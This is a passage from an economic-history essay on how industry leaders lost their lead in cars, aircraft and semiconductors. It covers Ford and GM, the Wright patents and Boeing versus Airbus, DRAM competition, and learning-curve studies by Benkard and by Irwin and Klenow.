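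Mergers came closer to putting the industry under one owner. William Durant, a carriage maker who had taken over Buick, formed GM in 1908 and quickly added Olds, Cadillac and about a dozen other carmakers. In 1909 he arranged to buy Ford for $8 million but could not raise the cash. If bankers had lent him the money, GM would probably have started the 1910s with more than a third of the market, and Ford's assembly line would have belonged to GM.

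### Ford's lead and how General Motors took it

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at $825. It was sturdy and easy to repair. Ford sold essentially the same car for 19 years, so it could design its factories around one product. In 1913 it began using a moving assembly line. Before that, workers walked from car to car carrying parts and tools. Now a conveyor brought each car to them, and each worker repeated one small task. The parts were close to identical, so nobody had to file them to fit.

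According to American Heritage's *Citizen Ford*, a Model T at first took twelve and a half hours to make, and by 1925 Ford was finishing one every ten seconds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because thousands of cars were on the lines at once, but both the labour per car and the price fell sharply. By the 1920s a Model T cost as little as $260, even though prices in general had nearly doubled since 1908. Henry Ford said that each dollar he cut from the price brought him a thousand new buyers. The added sales increased the scale of production, which allowed further price cuts.

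In 1921 Ford sold more than half of all new cars in the United States, and GM sold about one in eight. If only cost and scale had mattered, Ford's lead should have been very hard to reverse.

Alfred Sloan became GM's president in 1923, when many customers already owned a car and wanted a better one. GM competed by offering closed cars, with a roof and glass windows, which rose from about a tenth of the market in 1919 to more than four-fifths in 1927. It also lent buyers money through its own finance company, and its dealers accepted old cars in part payment. It changed its models every year, so that a three-year-old car looked dated.

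These policies reinforced one another. Chevrolet was GM's cheapest brand, and its most popular model in 1927 was a closed two-door car that cost $695, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *The Chevrolet That Defeated Henry Ford*. A family that traded in an old car worth $200 would owe $495, or about $41 a month for a year before interest. A new Model T was cheaper, but the Chevrolet had a more powerful engine and a conventional gearbox, and buyers could pay for it in installments.

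Used cars hurt Ford more directly. A buyer with little money could get a three- or four-year-old car with more features for the price of a new Model T. Chevy Hardcore's *Top 5 Chevy Moments Of All Time*, an enthusiast's account, says buyers paid for more than two-thirds of new cars in instalments, a practice Henry Ford opposed. It also says Chevrolet bought and scrapped 650,000 used cars between 1927 and 1930 to protect its new-car sales.

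Sales of the Model T peaked at two million in 1923. Ford stopped making it in 1927, after building 15 million. The historian Sally Clarke writes in *The Fifteenth Millionth Model T* that the car's falling market share forced the shutdown and that a low price was no longer enough to sustain its sales. Ford's plants stood idle for about six months while engineers prepared the Model A, and GM's market share rose above 40 percent that year. The Model A briefly restored Ford's lead, but GM led again from 1931.

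Ford still had lower costs, but they had become less valuable because its experience and machinery were specific to a car that fewer people wanted. Its learning curve had also flattened, since at two million cars a year Ford would have needed more than seven years to double its total output of 15 million.

GM's methods were also no secret, and Ford had the money to copy them all years earlier. Henry Ford refused, and because his family owned the entire company, no shareholder could overrule him. A more flexible owner might have kept the lead much longer.

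### General Motors and Toyota

GM's lead lasted far longer than Ford's. It was the world's largest carmaker by sales every year from 1931 to 2007. In 1954 it sold 50.7 percent of new cars in the United States, according to *Market Share and Median Prices for General Motors' Five Brands, 1954*, a chart from Clarke's book on the industry. Its Chevrolet brand alone had 25.6 percent.

Starting a new car company in the United States had become almost impossible by then, so GM's most dangerous challengers came from abroad. Toyota grew out of a maker of automatic looms and entered the car business in the 1930s, some forty years after the American pioneers. Ford and GM then dominated the Japanese market from assembly plants in Japan. A 1936 law restricted foreign producers, and both companies had stopped production in Japan by 1939. Without that protection, Toyota might well have failed like other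 late entrants.

After the war, Toyota developed small cars for Japan, where fuel was expensive. It also found ways to make them with fewer defects and less stock. Parts arrived at the line shortly before workers needed them, and any worker who saw a fault could stop the line so the team could find the cause.

American buyers wanted larger cars until fuel prices jumped in the 1970s. In 1967 intermediate and standard models made up more than 70 percent of new car sales and subcompacts, including imports, 9.3 percent, according to the National Academies. By early 1980 subcompacts were the largest class, and standard cars had fallen to 12.5 percent. Like Ford in the 1920s, GM had spent decades perfecting a kind of car that fewer people were buying.

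In 1981 the American government gave domestic carmakers some time to adjust by persuading Japan to limit its car exports, but Japanese companies responded by building factories in the United States. In 1984 Toyota opened a plant jointly with GM in Fremont, California, where GM's managers could study Toyota's methods at first hand. GM was slow to apply them elsewhere, evidently because such a huge company was hard to reorganise even when its managers knew how Toyota worked.

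Toyota passed GM in world sales in 2008, and GM went bankrupt the following year. GM regained the lead in 2011, when an earthquake disrupted production in Japan, and Volkswagen held it for several years later that decade. Toyota is first again, with 2.66 million sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the newspaper Nikkei in 芯智讯's *比亚迪跃居全球第四！* (2026). That is roughly an eighth of the world market, well short of the half of the US market that GM once held.

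### Electric cars

Electric cars gave newcomers another opening. GM was a modern pioneer with the EV1, but withdrew it after leasing it to about a thousand drivers in the late 1990s. Tesla, a Californian start-up, delivered its first car in 2008 and later took over the Fremont plant that GM and Toyota had shared. Tesla became the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In 2014 it promised not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith, whereas Selden's licensees had gone to court to enforce his.

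BYD, the Chinese company that overtook Tesla, made batteries before it made cars, which fits Klepper's finding that experience in a related industry helps. BYD outsold Tesla over the whole of 2025 (Lye 2026, *BYD sold more EVs globally than Tesla in Q2 2026*), but lost the lead for one quarter after China ended a tax exemption for electric cars. The following totals for battery-electric cars come from the quarterly figures in Lye (2026) and Fazal (2026, *BYD vs Tesla 2026*).

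| 2026 | BYD | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 310,000 | 358,023 |
| April to June | 557,090 | 480,126 |
| July to September | about 762,000 | 486,532 |
| Nine months | 1,629,957 | 1,324,681 |

In July, Ren (2026) reported in *China’s BYD surpasses Tesla to regain lead in global EV race* that exports drove BYD's recovery. Tesla is unusually dependent on two models, which made up 98 percent of its third-quarter deliveries. Ford had a similar weakness when it relied on the Model T, although Tesla updates its cars much more often.

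BYD's lead is modest. It had 17 percent of world sales of battery-electric cars in the third quarter, up from 13 percent in the second, according to Counterpoint data cited in Ancsy (2026), *A kínai BYD maradt a világ legnagyobb elektromosautó-beszállítója a harmadik negyedévben*. In China, the BYD brand sold just over 16 percent of battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars from January to September, and the ten largest brands together sold 56 percent, as 快科技's *BBA集体跌冒烟！1-9月新能源销量榜出炉* (2026) reports. This market is far less concentrated than the American one was in 1930, and most of its shakeout may still be ahead.

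BYD sold 1.32 million vehicles worldwide in the third quarter, including plug-in hybrids, and passed GM for the first time to become the fourth-largest carmaker, up from eleventh in the first quarter. It sold 490,168 vehicles in October (Vimal, 2026, *BYD October NEV sales rise 11% to extend six-month streak*), while Toyota sold 921,847 in September (Youd, 2026, *Toyota’s global sales fall 3% in September*). BYD would have to almost double its sales to overtake Toyota as the largest carmaker.

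Olds led American car making for three years, Ford for most of two decades, and GM for more than half a century. None of them came close to selling every car, even when Ford sold more than half. The industry stayed concentrated throughout, and newcomers displaced the largest firms only after foreign competition and new kinds of car reopened the market. Someone in 1921 could have correctly predicted that a few companies would dominate American car making for the next fifty years but picked the wrong leader.

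## Aircraft from the Wright brothers to Boeing and Airbus

The first American carmakers had dozens of rivals within a few years, but for a while the Wright brothers were the only people who could fly an aeroplane properly. Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. By October 1905 they could stay in the air for more than half an hour. Nobody in Europe flew even a one-kilometre circuit until January 1908.

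The Wright brothers' main discovery was how to stop a plane from tipping over sideways. The pilot pulled wires that twisted the wings in opposite directions, so that one side gained lift and the other lost it. Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, notes that the brothers believed their 1906 patent covered any system that moved the outer parts of the wings in opposite directions, not only this mechanism.

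The Wrights then stopped flying from October 1905 to May 1908 while they looked for buyers, because they feared that anyone who watched could copy their machine. When Wilbur flew in public in France in August 1908, he was clearly far ahead of the French.

By the summer of 1909 the Wrights had lost their lead. Louis Blériot flew a French monoplane across the English Channel in July. At an air meeting in Reims that August, Henri Farman won the distance prize in a plane of his own design, and Glenn Curtiss, an American motorcycle maker, won the main speed prize. Both men's planes had ailerons, hinged flaps that do the same job as the Wrights' method of twisting the whole wing. By 1915 every aeroplane used ailerons. The Wrights' lead had lasted almost six years from their first flight, but only about one year after rivals could see what they had built.

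### The patent suits and the 1917 pool

The brothers sued Curtiss in August 1909. According to ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*, Judge John Hazel ordered Curtiss's company to stop infringing in January 1910, but the order lasted only a few months. Hazel had also upheld Selden's car patent in 1900. This time the appeal court agreed with him, and Orville won the case in 1914, two years after Wilbur died.

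Henry Ford then put Curtiss in touch with W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had defeated Selden. Crisp had Curtiss slightly change how his pilots worked the ailerons, which forced the Wright company to start a new suit. Orville sold the company soon afterwards. The Wrights' patent had passed the legal test that Selden's had failed, but it did not preserve their lead.

The company's successor, Wright-Martin, demanded as much as $1,000 a plane. As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, some manufacturers hesitated to accept military contracts because they might face patent suits. In February 1917, Congress passed a bill that allowed the government to acquire the basic patents. In March, a federal committee on aeronautics proposed that manufacturers share their patents in a pool, with a royalty of 1.25 percent instead of the 5 percent that Wright-Martin wanted, as *The Wright/Smithsonian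 Controversy* recounts.

Under the final agreement, members of the pool paid $200 for each plane they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of it, Curtiss $40, and the association that ran the pool $25. The navy soon had these payments halved. Members could use nearly all of each other's remaining airframe patents for free, including future ones, unless arbitrators decided that an invention was exceptional. By 1933 the Wright and Curtiss companies had collected $2 million each, and all other patent holders together had collected $360,000. The pool lasted until 1975.

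American aviation was behind Europe's by 1917. Apart from naval crews in Curtiss flying boats, every American airman who fought in the war flew a plane designed in Europe. Historians disagree about how much the patent suits contributed to this.

The traditional account blames the Wright patent lawsuits for distracting the two strongest American makers and frightening off others. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that government officials invented the problem in 1917 to get patents cheaply. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), points out that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after winning in court, and that he went on to build the country's leading aircraft business. *Patent Wars Sidebar* adds that, by Katznelson and Howells'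 count, American production, patents and investment were all rising before the patent pool existed. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of their main factual claims.

The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), has a simpler explanation. Between 1908 and 1913, Germany spent $28 million on aviation and the United States spent $435,000, less than Chile or Greece. European governments bought planes and ran research laboratories, while American pilots mostly flew old designs at air shows.

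Crouch's figures are the most persuasive evidence in the dispute. Patent suits might have discouraged private investors, but they can hardly explain why the army and navy bought so little. Katznelson and Howells show that the suits did not stop the industry from growing. This does not show that the suits did no harm, since war orders from Europe would have made the industry grow anyway. Katznelson and Howells also suspect that the patent pool slowed innovation, because patenting declined and sales stagnated for a decade afterwards. But after the armistice, the military also cancelled its orders and cheap surplus planes flooded the market.

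### The Boeing 247 and the Douglas DC-3

The first modern airliner was the Boeing 247, which entered service in 1933. It was all metal, with two engines, a retractable undercarriage and ten seats. Boeing belonged to the same group of companies as United Air Lines and reserved the first 60 planes for United. United's competitor TWA would have had to wait more than a year, so it asked other manufacturers for a better plane.

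Douglas, a Californian company that had mostly built military planes, flew a prototype airliner in July 1933. Its 14-seat DC-2 entered service in May 1934 and its 21-seat DC-3 in June 1936. Boeing therefore had the best airliner for only about a year. It built 75 Boeing 247s, while Douglas built more than 600 DC-3s for airlines and about 10,000 military versions. Boeing had kept the 247 for a sister company, which gave a large customer a reason to pay Douglas for a competing plane.

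Because of the patent pool, airframe patents gave Boeing little protection, and most of the improvement in this kind of plane was still to come. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, reports that the cost of flying one seat one mile in a two-engine airliner fell from 7.5 cents in 1933 to 2.2 cents in 1956. Manufacturers achieved this with larger airframes, better engines and many small changes, so being first with the basic design secured only a small part of the eventual gain.

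Bittlingmayer reproduces figures for the planes that American passenger airlines had in service. Some of them, as percentages of the fleet, are:

| Year | Douglas | Boeing | Lockheed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| 1935 | 17.7 | 28.6 | 18.1 |
| 1938 | 61.9 | 16.9 | 19.5 |
| 1944 | 93.4 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 1953 | 50.8 | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 1956 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 17.4 |
| 1962 | 39.4 | 15.6 | 21.8 |
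| 1965 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 17.6 |

In 1944 Douglas came closer to a monopoly than Ford or GM ever did, partly because nobody was developing new airliners for sale during the war. By 1953 its share had fallen to about half. Lockheed and Convair had taken many of its customers with newer designs, even though Douglas had far more experience building airliners than either. Because airlines keep planes for many years, these shares changed more slowly than shares of sales.

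### The Comet and the Boeing 707

Britain introduced the first jet airliner, de Havilland's Comet, which began carrying passengers between London and Johannesburg on 2 May 1952. It cruised at more than 450 miles an hour, compared with little more than 300 for the best propeller airliners. Foreign airlines soon ordered it.

In January and April 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board, and the airline grounded the rest. To find the cause, government engineers put a Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate thousands of flights. Eventually the cabin wall tore near the corner of a window. Each flight had stretched and weakened the metal, a process called fatigue. A public inquiry published the findings, so Boeing and Douglas could learn from the accidents without having similar ones themselves.

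De Havilland needed four years to bring back a larger, stronger Comet. It crossed the Atlantic with paying passengers on 4 October 1958, and Pan American's first Boeing 707 followed on 26 October. The 707 carried about twice as many people. De Havilland built a little over a hundred Comets of all kinds, while Boeing built about a thousand 707s, including military versions.

The Comet thus had a lead of about six and a half years over the first American jet airliner, but it was grounded for most of that time. A Soviet jet, the Tupolev Tu-104, entered service in 1956. Without the crashes, de Havilland would surely have sold more planes, but it probably wouldn't have stayed ahead of Boeing for long, because the early Comet had only about 40 seats and could not cross the Atlantic without stopping.

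Boeing became strong in jets by building bombers for the US Air Force, not by selling airliners. It spent $16 million of its own money on a prototype that could become either a military tanker or an airliner, and the Air Force ordered the tankers first. In 1956 Boeing had built less than 1 percent of the American airline fleet, so nobody looking only at airline customers would have picked it as the next leader. Nine years later it was ahead of Douglas, whose jet, the DC-8, had entered service less than a year after Boeing's 707.

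### Learning and forgetting at Lockheed

Douglas's experience in building planes did not make it very hard to displace, even if practice makes planes cheaper to build. One reason is that airlines wanted a different kind of plane. Another is that the savings from practice fade over time, as the economist Lanier Benkard showed with Lockheed's records in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000).

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars, wide-body jets with three engines, between 1970 and 1984. Benkard obtained the hours that Lockheed's own workers spent on each plane, with complete figures for 238. At first the hours fell as the usual learning curve predicts. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

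Benkard tested several explanations. A strike in late 1977 did not fit, since it came when Lockheed was building few planes anyway. An ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well, with hours falling 30 percent for each doubling of output, but it could not account for the later rise. He therefore replaced total output with a stock of experience that shrinks over time:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

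Here Eₜ is the firm's experience at the start of month t, qₜ₋₁ is the number of planes it finished in the previous month, and δ is the fraction of experience the firm keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm loses no experience and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

He estimated δ at 0.96, which leaves only 61 percent of the original stock after twelve months. Doubling the stock cut the hours per plane by about 36 percent. Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, and each slump led to layoffs. When production recovered, the company could not always rehire the same people. Its union contract added to the loss of experience, because one vacancy could move as many as ten workers into jobs they then had to learn.

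Experience also carried over only partly between versions of the plane. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version, the L-1011-500, built in the same factories. Experience with the older versions was worth only about 70 percent as much in building it, so the first L-1011-500 took roughly 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type would have.

Suppose two firms build planes at the same steady rate and one starts two years before the other. With Benkard's estimates, the leader uses about 35 percent less labour per plane than its rival when the rival has been building for one year, but under 4 percent less after five years. If neither firm forgot anything and they otherwise learned at the same rate, the leader would still use 19 percent less after five years. Forgetting removes most of the advantage because the experience gained from planes built long ago eventually fades almost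 completely.

As on an ordinary learning curve, a leader that always outsells its rival keeps its advantage, and a leader that builds twice as many planes as its rival uses about 35 percent less labour on each. But if the leader stopped production for a year, its labour per plane would rise by more than a third.

The study covers one type of plane, at a company with unusually irregular production, and leaves out engines, materials and the parts Lockheed bought from others. Benkard noted that researchers had documented forgetting in only two other industries, shipbuilding and service franchises, which also rely heavily on the skills of workers who come and go. A company that can store what it has learned in machines or software may retain it much longer.

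### Why only two makers of large jets remain

Lockheed's worst problem was that McDonnell Douglas had built a very similar plane, the DC-10, at the same time. Neither company could produce enough to get its costs down. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built a single version at a steady 40 a year, about twice its real average, each plane would have needed 15 percent less labour. The price of an L-1011 rarely covered even the cost of building one more. Lockheed lost several billion dollars and stopped making airliners.

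Designing a new plane had also become very expensive. Mowery gives the development cost of the DC-3 as about $3 million, the DC-8 as nearly $112 million, and the Boeing 747, from around 1970, as nearly $2 billion. The newest large jets, such as the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380, each cost more than $20 billion to develop. Adjusted for inflation, development costs grew nearly 20 percent a year between 1930 and 1970. The manufacturer has to spend most of this money before it knows how well the plane will sell.

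Suppose a new jet costs $20 billion to develop and each one sells for $20 million more than it costs to build. The maker has to sell 1,000 to break even, ignoring interest. If airlines want 2,500 planes of that size, two makers can sell 1,250 each and earn a profit. Three would sell about 830 each, and all of them would lose money. Real planes often do worse. Airbus sold only 251 A380s, so the development cost was about $80 million per plane.

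Convair stopped making airliners in the 1960s after heavy losses on its jets. Douglas ran short of money and merged with the military planemaker McDonnell in 1967, and Boeing bought the combined company in 1997. Mowery attributes these exits to the cost and risk of developing new planes, and to the growing difference between military and civil technology, which meant that defence work paid for less of an airliner's design. He finds little evidence that patents caused the exits.

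On costs alone, Boeing might have ended up with the whole market. European governments prevented this by paying for a rival. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German manufacturers, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Governments lent much of the money to develop each plane and were repaid from sales, so taxpayers bore much of the loss if a plane sold badly. The first model, the A300, entered service in 1974. It sold so slowly that in 1977 Airbus lent four to an American airline, Eastern, which bought 23 after a six-month trial.

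The European Union defended this aid by arguing that the American government subsidised Boeing indirectly through military contracts. Benkard's results count slightly against the version of this argument in which military production gave Boeing useful experience. If only 70 percent of experience carried over between two versions of the same airliner, practice at building bombers probably did little to reduce the cost of building passenger jets. Military money for research and new factories did help, as the 707 shows. The World Trade Organization eventually ruled that both sides had given illegal subsidies.

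Airbus first delivered more jets than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Boeing led again from 2012 to 2018, and in 2018 it delivered 806 jets, six more than Airbus. Regulators then grounded Boeing's new 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. A 2021 commentary in Asia Times blames the crashes on managers who wanted to avoid a longer and costlier redesign. As with the Comet, a safety failure gave a competitor an opportunity, but Boeing was large enough to survive it and had orders for years ahead.

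The table shows how many commercial jets each company has delivered since 2023. Airbus's totals come from its *Deliveries up 4% year on year to 793 commercial aircraft in 2025* (2026), Boeing's 2025 figure from Boeing (2026), and the 2026 figures from Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026).

| Year | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 735 | 528 |
| 2024 | 766 | 348 |
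| 2025 | 793 | 600 |
| January to October 2026 | 621 | 524 |

Airbus's share of combined Airbus and Boeing deliveries fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 54 percent in the first ten months of 2026. Airbus needs a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870 for the year, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Boeing plans to raise 737 production to 47 a month in early 2027, but a shortage of wings is holding back production.

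In 2025 Airbus delivered more single-aisle jets than Boeing, 700 to 447, but Boeing delivered more of the larger wide-body planes, 153 to 93.

### COMAC

China is now trying to do what Europe did. COMAC, a state-owned company founded in 2008, makes the C919, a single-aisle jet about the size of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It delivered the first one in December 2022 and had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, all to Chinese airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Airbus delivers more A320-family jets than that in an average month.

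COMAC's deliveries have also slowed and are down 35 percent in 2026. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes the fall to trade tensions that have restricted the company's access to Western engines and electronics. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that the US Department of Commerce has limited the number of parts it licenses for export to COMAC.

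Safety approval is another obstacle to selling abroad. In July 2026, European pilots had nearly finished flight-testing the C919 and had found no major hardware risks, according to sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). It was still unclear when European regulators would certify the jet.

China's airlines buy enough planes to keep COMAC in business for decades, even if it exports very few. Airbus also took decades to catch up, but the American government let it buy as many American engines as it needed for the first A300s, an advantage that COMAC lacks.

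## Semiconductors from the transistor to chip foundries

The American telephone monopoly AT&T taught its rivals how to make the transistor, whereas the Wright brothers had stopped flying for more than two years so that nobody could copy their plane. A transistor is an electronic switch and amplifier, and a modern chip contains billions of them. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented it in 1947 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. The transistor did the same job as a vacuum tube but was much smaller and more reliable.

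After the US government sued to break up AT&T in January 1949, the company's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging a lot for the transistor. In April 1952 they invited representatives of almost 40 companies to a nine-day course on how transistors work and how to make them. More than 30 companies then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. Some Bell engineers also favoured wide licensing, because they expected to learn from other firms' improvements. The licensees included Texas Instruments and Sony, a struggling young company that went on to sell more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

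*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measures the effect of the licensing by counting how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents. It compares these with patents of the same age and technical field that had as many citations before 1952, and estimates that the licensing raised citations by other companies by about 135 percent. An earlier study, which counted more of Bell's patents as transistor patents, put the increase at 52 percent. Both figures are uncertain, because hardly any invention is comparable with the transistor, and other firms might have made the same improvements a few years later anyway.

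AT&T settled the lawsuit in 1956 with a consent decree. It kept its telephone monopoly, but it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It could still make transistors for its own network, but it could not lead the new market it had created.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that the 1956 decree increased later inventions based on Bell's patents by 17 percent in the first five years. The increase was about 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and 6 percent among larger or older companies. For the transistor itself, making the licences free in 1956 added little to the effect of the 1952 licences, so being able to get a licence seems to have mattered more than its price.

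The decree had no such effect in telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from AT&T's own factories, so a competitor could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. AT&T remained a monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984. A leader that shares its technology can therefore keep its market if it also controls the customers.

### From vacuum tubes to integrated circuits

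The big makers of vacuum tubes, such as RCA, General Electric and Sylvania, seemed well placed to lead in transistors too because they had money, factories and customers. At first they did well. In the late 1950s they dominated the market for transistors in consumer goods, while Texas Instruments and other smaller companies led in many higher-quality kinds, according to Time's *Transistor Transition*.

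The tube makers lost ground after Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor independently invented the integrated circuit, which combines many transistors on one piece of material. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that by 1965 the leading tube makers were no longer among the five largest American sellers of semiconductors. By 1975 only RCA was still in the top ten.

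Langlois and Steinmueller attribute this partly to management. The tube makers knew the technology, having made transistors for years, but semiconductors were a small part of their business and got little attention from senior managers. At Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Motorola, semiconductors dominated strategy. Specialising did not guarantee survival, though. Time magazine cited General Transistor as a remarkable example of fast growth, but EEJournal reports that its parent company closed it in 1960.

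The American government was the only customer for integrated circuits in 1962 and still bought more than half of them in 1965. It insisted on a second supplier for the chips it bought, which helped spread the technology to the leaders' rivals. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10 percent, and the American market had grown from $4 million to about $2.1 billion a year.

Employees spread the technology too. Shockley left Bell Labs and started a company near Palo Alto, California. In 1957, eight of his staff left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. One of them, Jean Hoerni, developed the planar process, in which a factory makes many transistors at once on a flat slice of silicon, called a wafer, under a protective layer of oxide. Noyce, another of the eight, then worked out how to connect the transistors with metal lines on top of the oxide. Most chips still use descendants of this method.

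Fairchild could not keep the people who knew how to do it. As in Klepper's account of Detroit, the best firm trained people who went on to lead its competitors. Charles Sporck left in 1967 to run National Semiconductor, Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, and Jerry Sanders and several colleagues founded AMD in 1969. By 1985 all three had passed Fairchild in revenue. Dataquest's *Industry and Technology Overview* (1986) ranks Intel eighth among the world's chipmakers that year, National ninth, AMD twelfth and Fairchild thirteenth.

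The five largest chip sellers have changed almost completely since then. The 1985 and 1998 rankings come from Dataquest, and the 2025 column uses industry estimates. The 2025 column leaves out the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for other companies to sell.

| Rank | 1985 | 1998 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NEC | Intel | Nvidia |
| 2 | Motorola | NEC | Samsung |
| 3 | Texas Instruments | Motorola | SK Hynix |
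| 4 | Hitachi | Toshiba | Intel |
| 5 | Toshiba | Texas Instruments | Micron |

None of the five leaders of 1985 was among the top five in 2025. Nvidia did not even exist until 1993.

### Memory chips

Computers keep the data they are working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), chips that store each bit as an electric charge. Each generation of DRAM holds four times as many bits as the one before, so 1K chips (1,024 bits) were followed by 4K, 16K, 64K and so on. Intel introduced the first successful DRAM, a 1K chip called the 1103, in 1970. By 1972 the 1103 was the best-selling integrated circuit in the world and brought in more than 90 percent of Intel's revenue.

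Intel's share of DRAM sales fell from about 83 percent in 1974 to little more than 1 percent in 1984. It lost its lead to other American firms before Japanese firms became dominant. Mostek, a Texas start-up founded by former Texas Instruments employees, designed a 4K chip that needed fewer connecting pins, and the company later led the 16K generation.

Japanese companies then overtook the Americans as a group. Langlois and Steinmueller give each country's peak share of every generation, in percent:

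| Chip | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 5 | 95 |
| 4K | 17 | 83 |
| 16K | 41 | 59 |
| 64K | 71 | 29 |
| 256K | 92 | 8 |
| 1M | 96 | 4 |
| 4M | 98 | 2 |

These figures leave out IBM and AT&T, which made many memory chips for their own use, so the United States lost less of its manufacturing ability than the table suggests.

Japan's opportunity came with the 16K chip. A recession had made American firms slow to build factories, and the three leading producers then had unexpected trouble making the chip. Japanese chipmakers belonged to large electronics companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, which could pay for new factories with profits from their other businesses. Specialist American chipmakers had no such parent and usually cut investment when sales fell.

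For the 64K chip, Japanese companies chose a cautious design they could make by scaling up their existing process. American companies tried radically new designs and new manufacturing methods at the same time. Intel, Mostek and National all ran into production problems, which gave the Japanese a head start on the learning curve.

Japanese firms also benefited from a type of circuit they had developed for desktop calculators, which used nearly half of Japan's integrated circuits in the early 1970s. The circuit, called CMOS, used little power and so suited portable devices, while American firms preferred the cheaper NMOS. By 1984 CMOS had become cheaper than NMOS and was quickly replacing it in almost everything. Much of the American firms' experience was now out of date, as Ford's experience with the Model T had been in 1927.

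DRAM prices collapsed in 1985, and Intel decided to leave the market. The only American companies that kept selling DRAM to others were Micron, which made its chips in Idaho, and Texas Instruments, which made them in Japan.

Japan's lead did not last, although many Americans had expected it to. Memory was the industry's highest-volume product, and they believed that whoever made the most of it would learn fastest and so gain an advantage in every other kind of chip. This was an early version of the forecast that a lead can reinforce itself until nobody can catch up. But American firms learned to make good CMOS circuits by producing other chips, such as microprocessors, and they copied Japanese quality control. Between 1986 and 1991 the share of chips that worked rose from 60 to 84 percent at American firms and from 75 to 93 percent at Japanese firms. The Americans were still behind, but they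 specialised in chips whose design mattered more than their manufacturing cost, and by the mid-1990s the United States again had a larger share of world chip sales than Japan.

Japan's lead in memory did not last either. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut production. This raised prices, which helped newcomers elsewhere, including the South Korean company Samsung. Samsung had never made a 4K or 16K chip and started with a 64K design licensed from Micron. Like the Japanese chipmakers, it was part of a large group of companies and could keep investing through downturns. By 1995 it sold more DRAM than anyone else, and in Langlois and Steinmueller's figures for 1996 it led with about 19 percent of the market.

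NEC and Hitachi eventually combined their DRAM businesses into a new company, Elpida. It went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. Samsung led the market for about three decades, until early 2025, when it was passed by SK Hynix, another South Korean company, which was ahead in the fast memory that AI chips need. Samsung regained first place by the end of the year. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now sell about nine-tenths of the world's DRAM, but even the leader has only about a third of the market.

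### How much rivals learn from one another

Chipmaking has an unusually clear learning curve. When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90 percent of its chips may be faulty. With experience, that share can fall below 10 percent. At those rates, a wafer with room for 100 chips yields about 90 good ones instead of 10 for about the same money, so each good chip costs about a ninth as much.

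Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, asked how much of this learning firms keep to themselves. They used quarterly sales of seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M, by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. In a slightly simplified form, their equations are

c = vE^(−b)

E = q + s(Q − q)

Here c is a firm's unit cost, v is a constant for each firm, E is the firm's experience, q is its total output so far, and Q is the world's total output so far. The number s measures how much a firm learns from a unit made by a rival, compared with one of its own. If s is 0, firms learn nothing from each other, and if it is 1, they all have the same experience.

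On average, cost fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled. A firm learned roughly three times as much from each unit it produced as from each unit a rival produced, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Irwin and Klenow found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, although faster learning was a popular explanation for their success.

Suppose the leader has made 800 chips and its only rival has made 100. Without spillovers, the leader is three doublings ahead, so its cost is 49 percent lower (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Now suppose s is one third, so each firm also gains a third of the other's experience. The leader's experience becomes 800 + 100/3, about 833, and the rival's becomes 100 + 800/3, about 367. The leader is then only 1.2 doublings ahead, and its cost is 23 percent lower.

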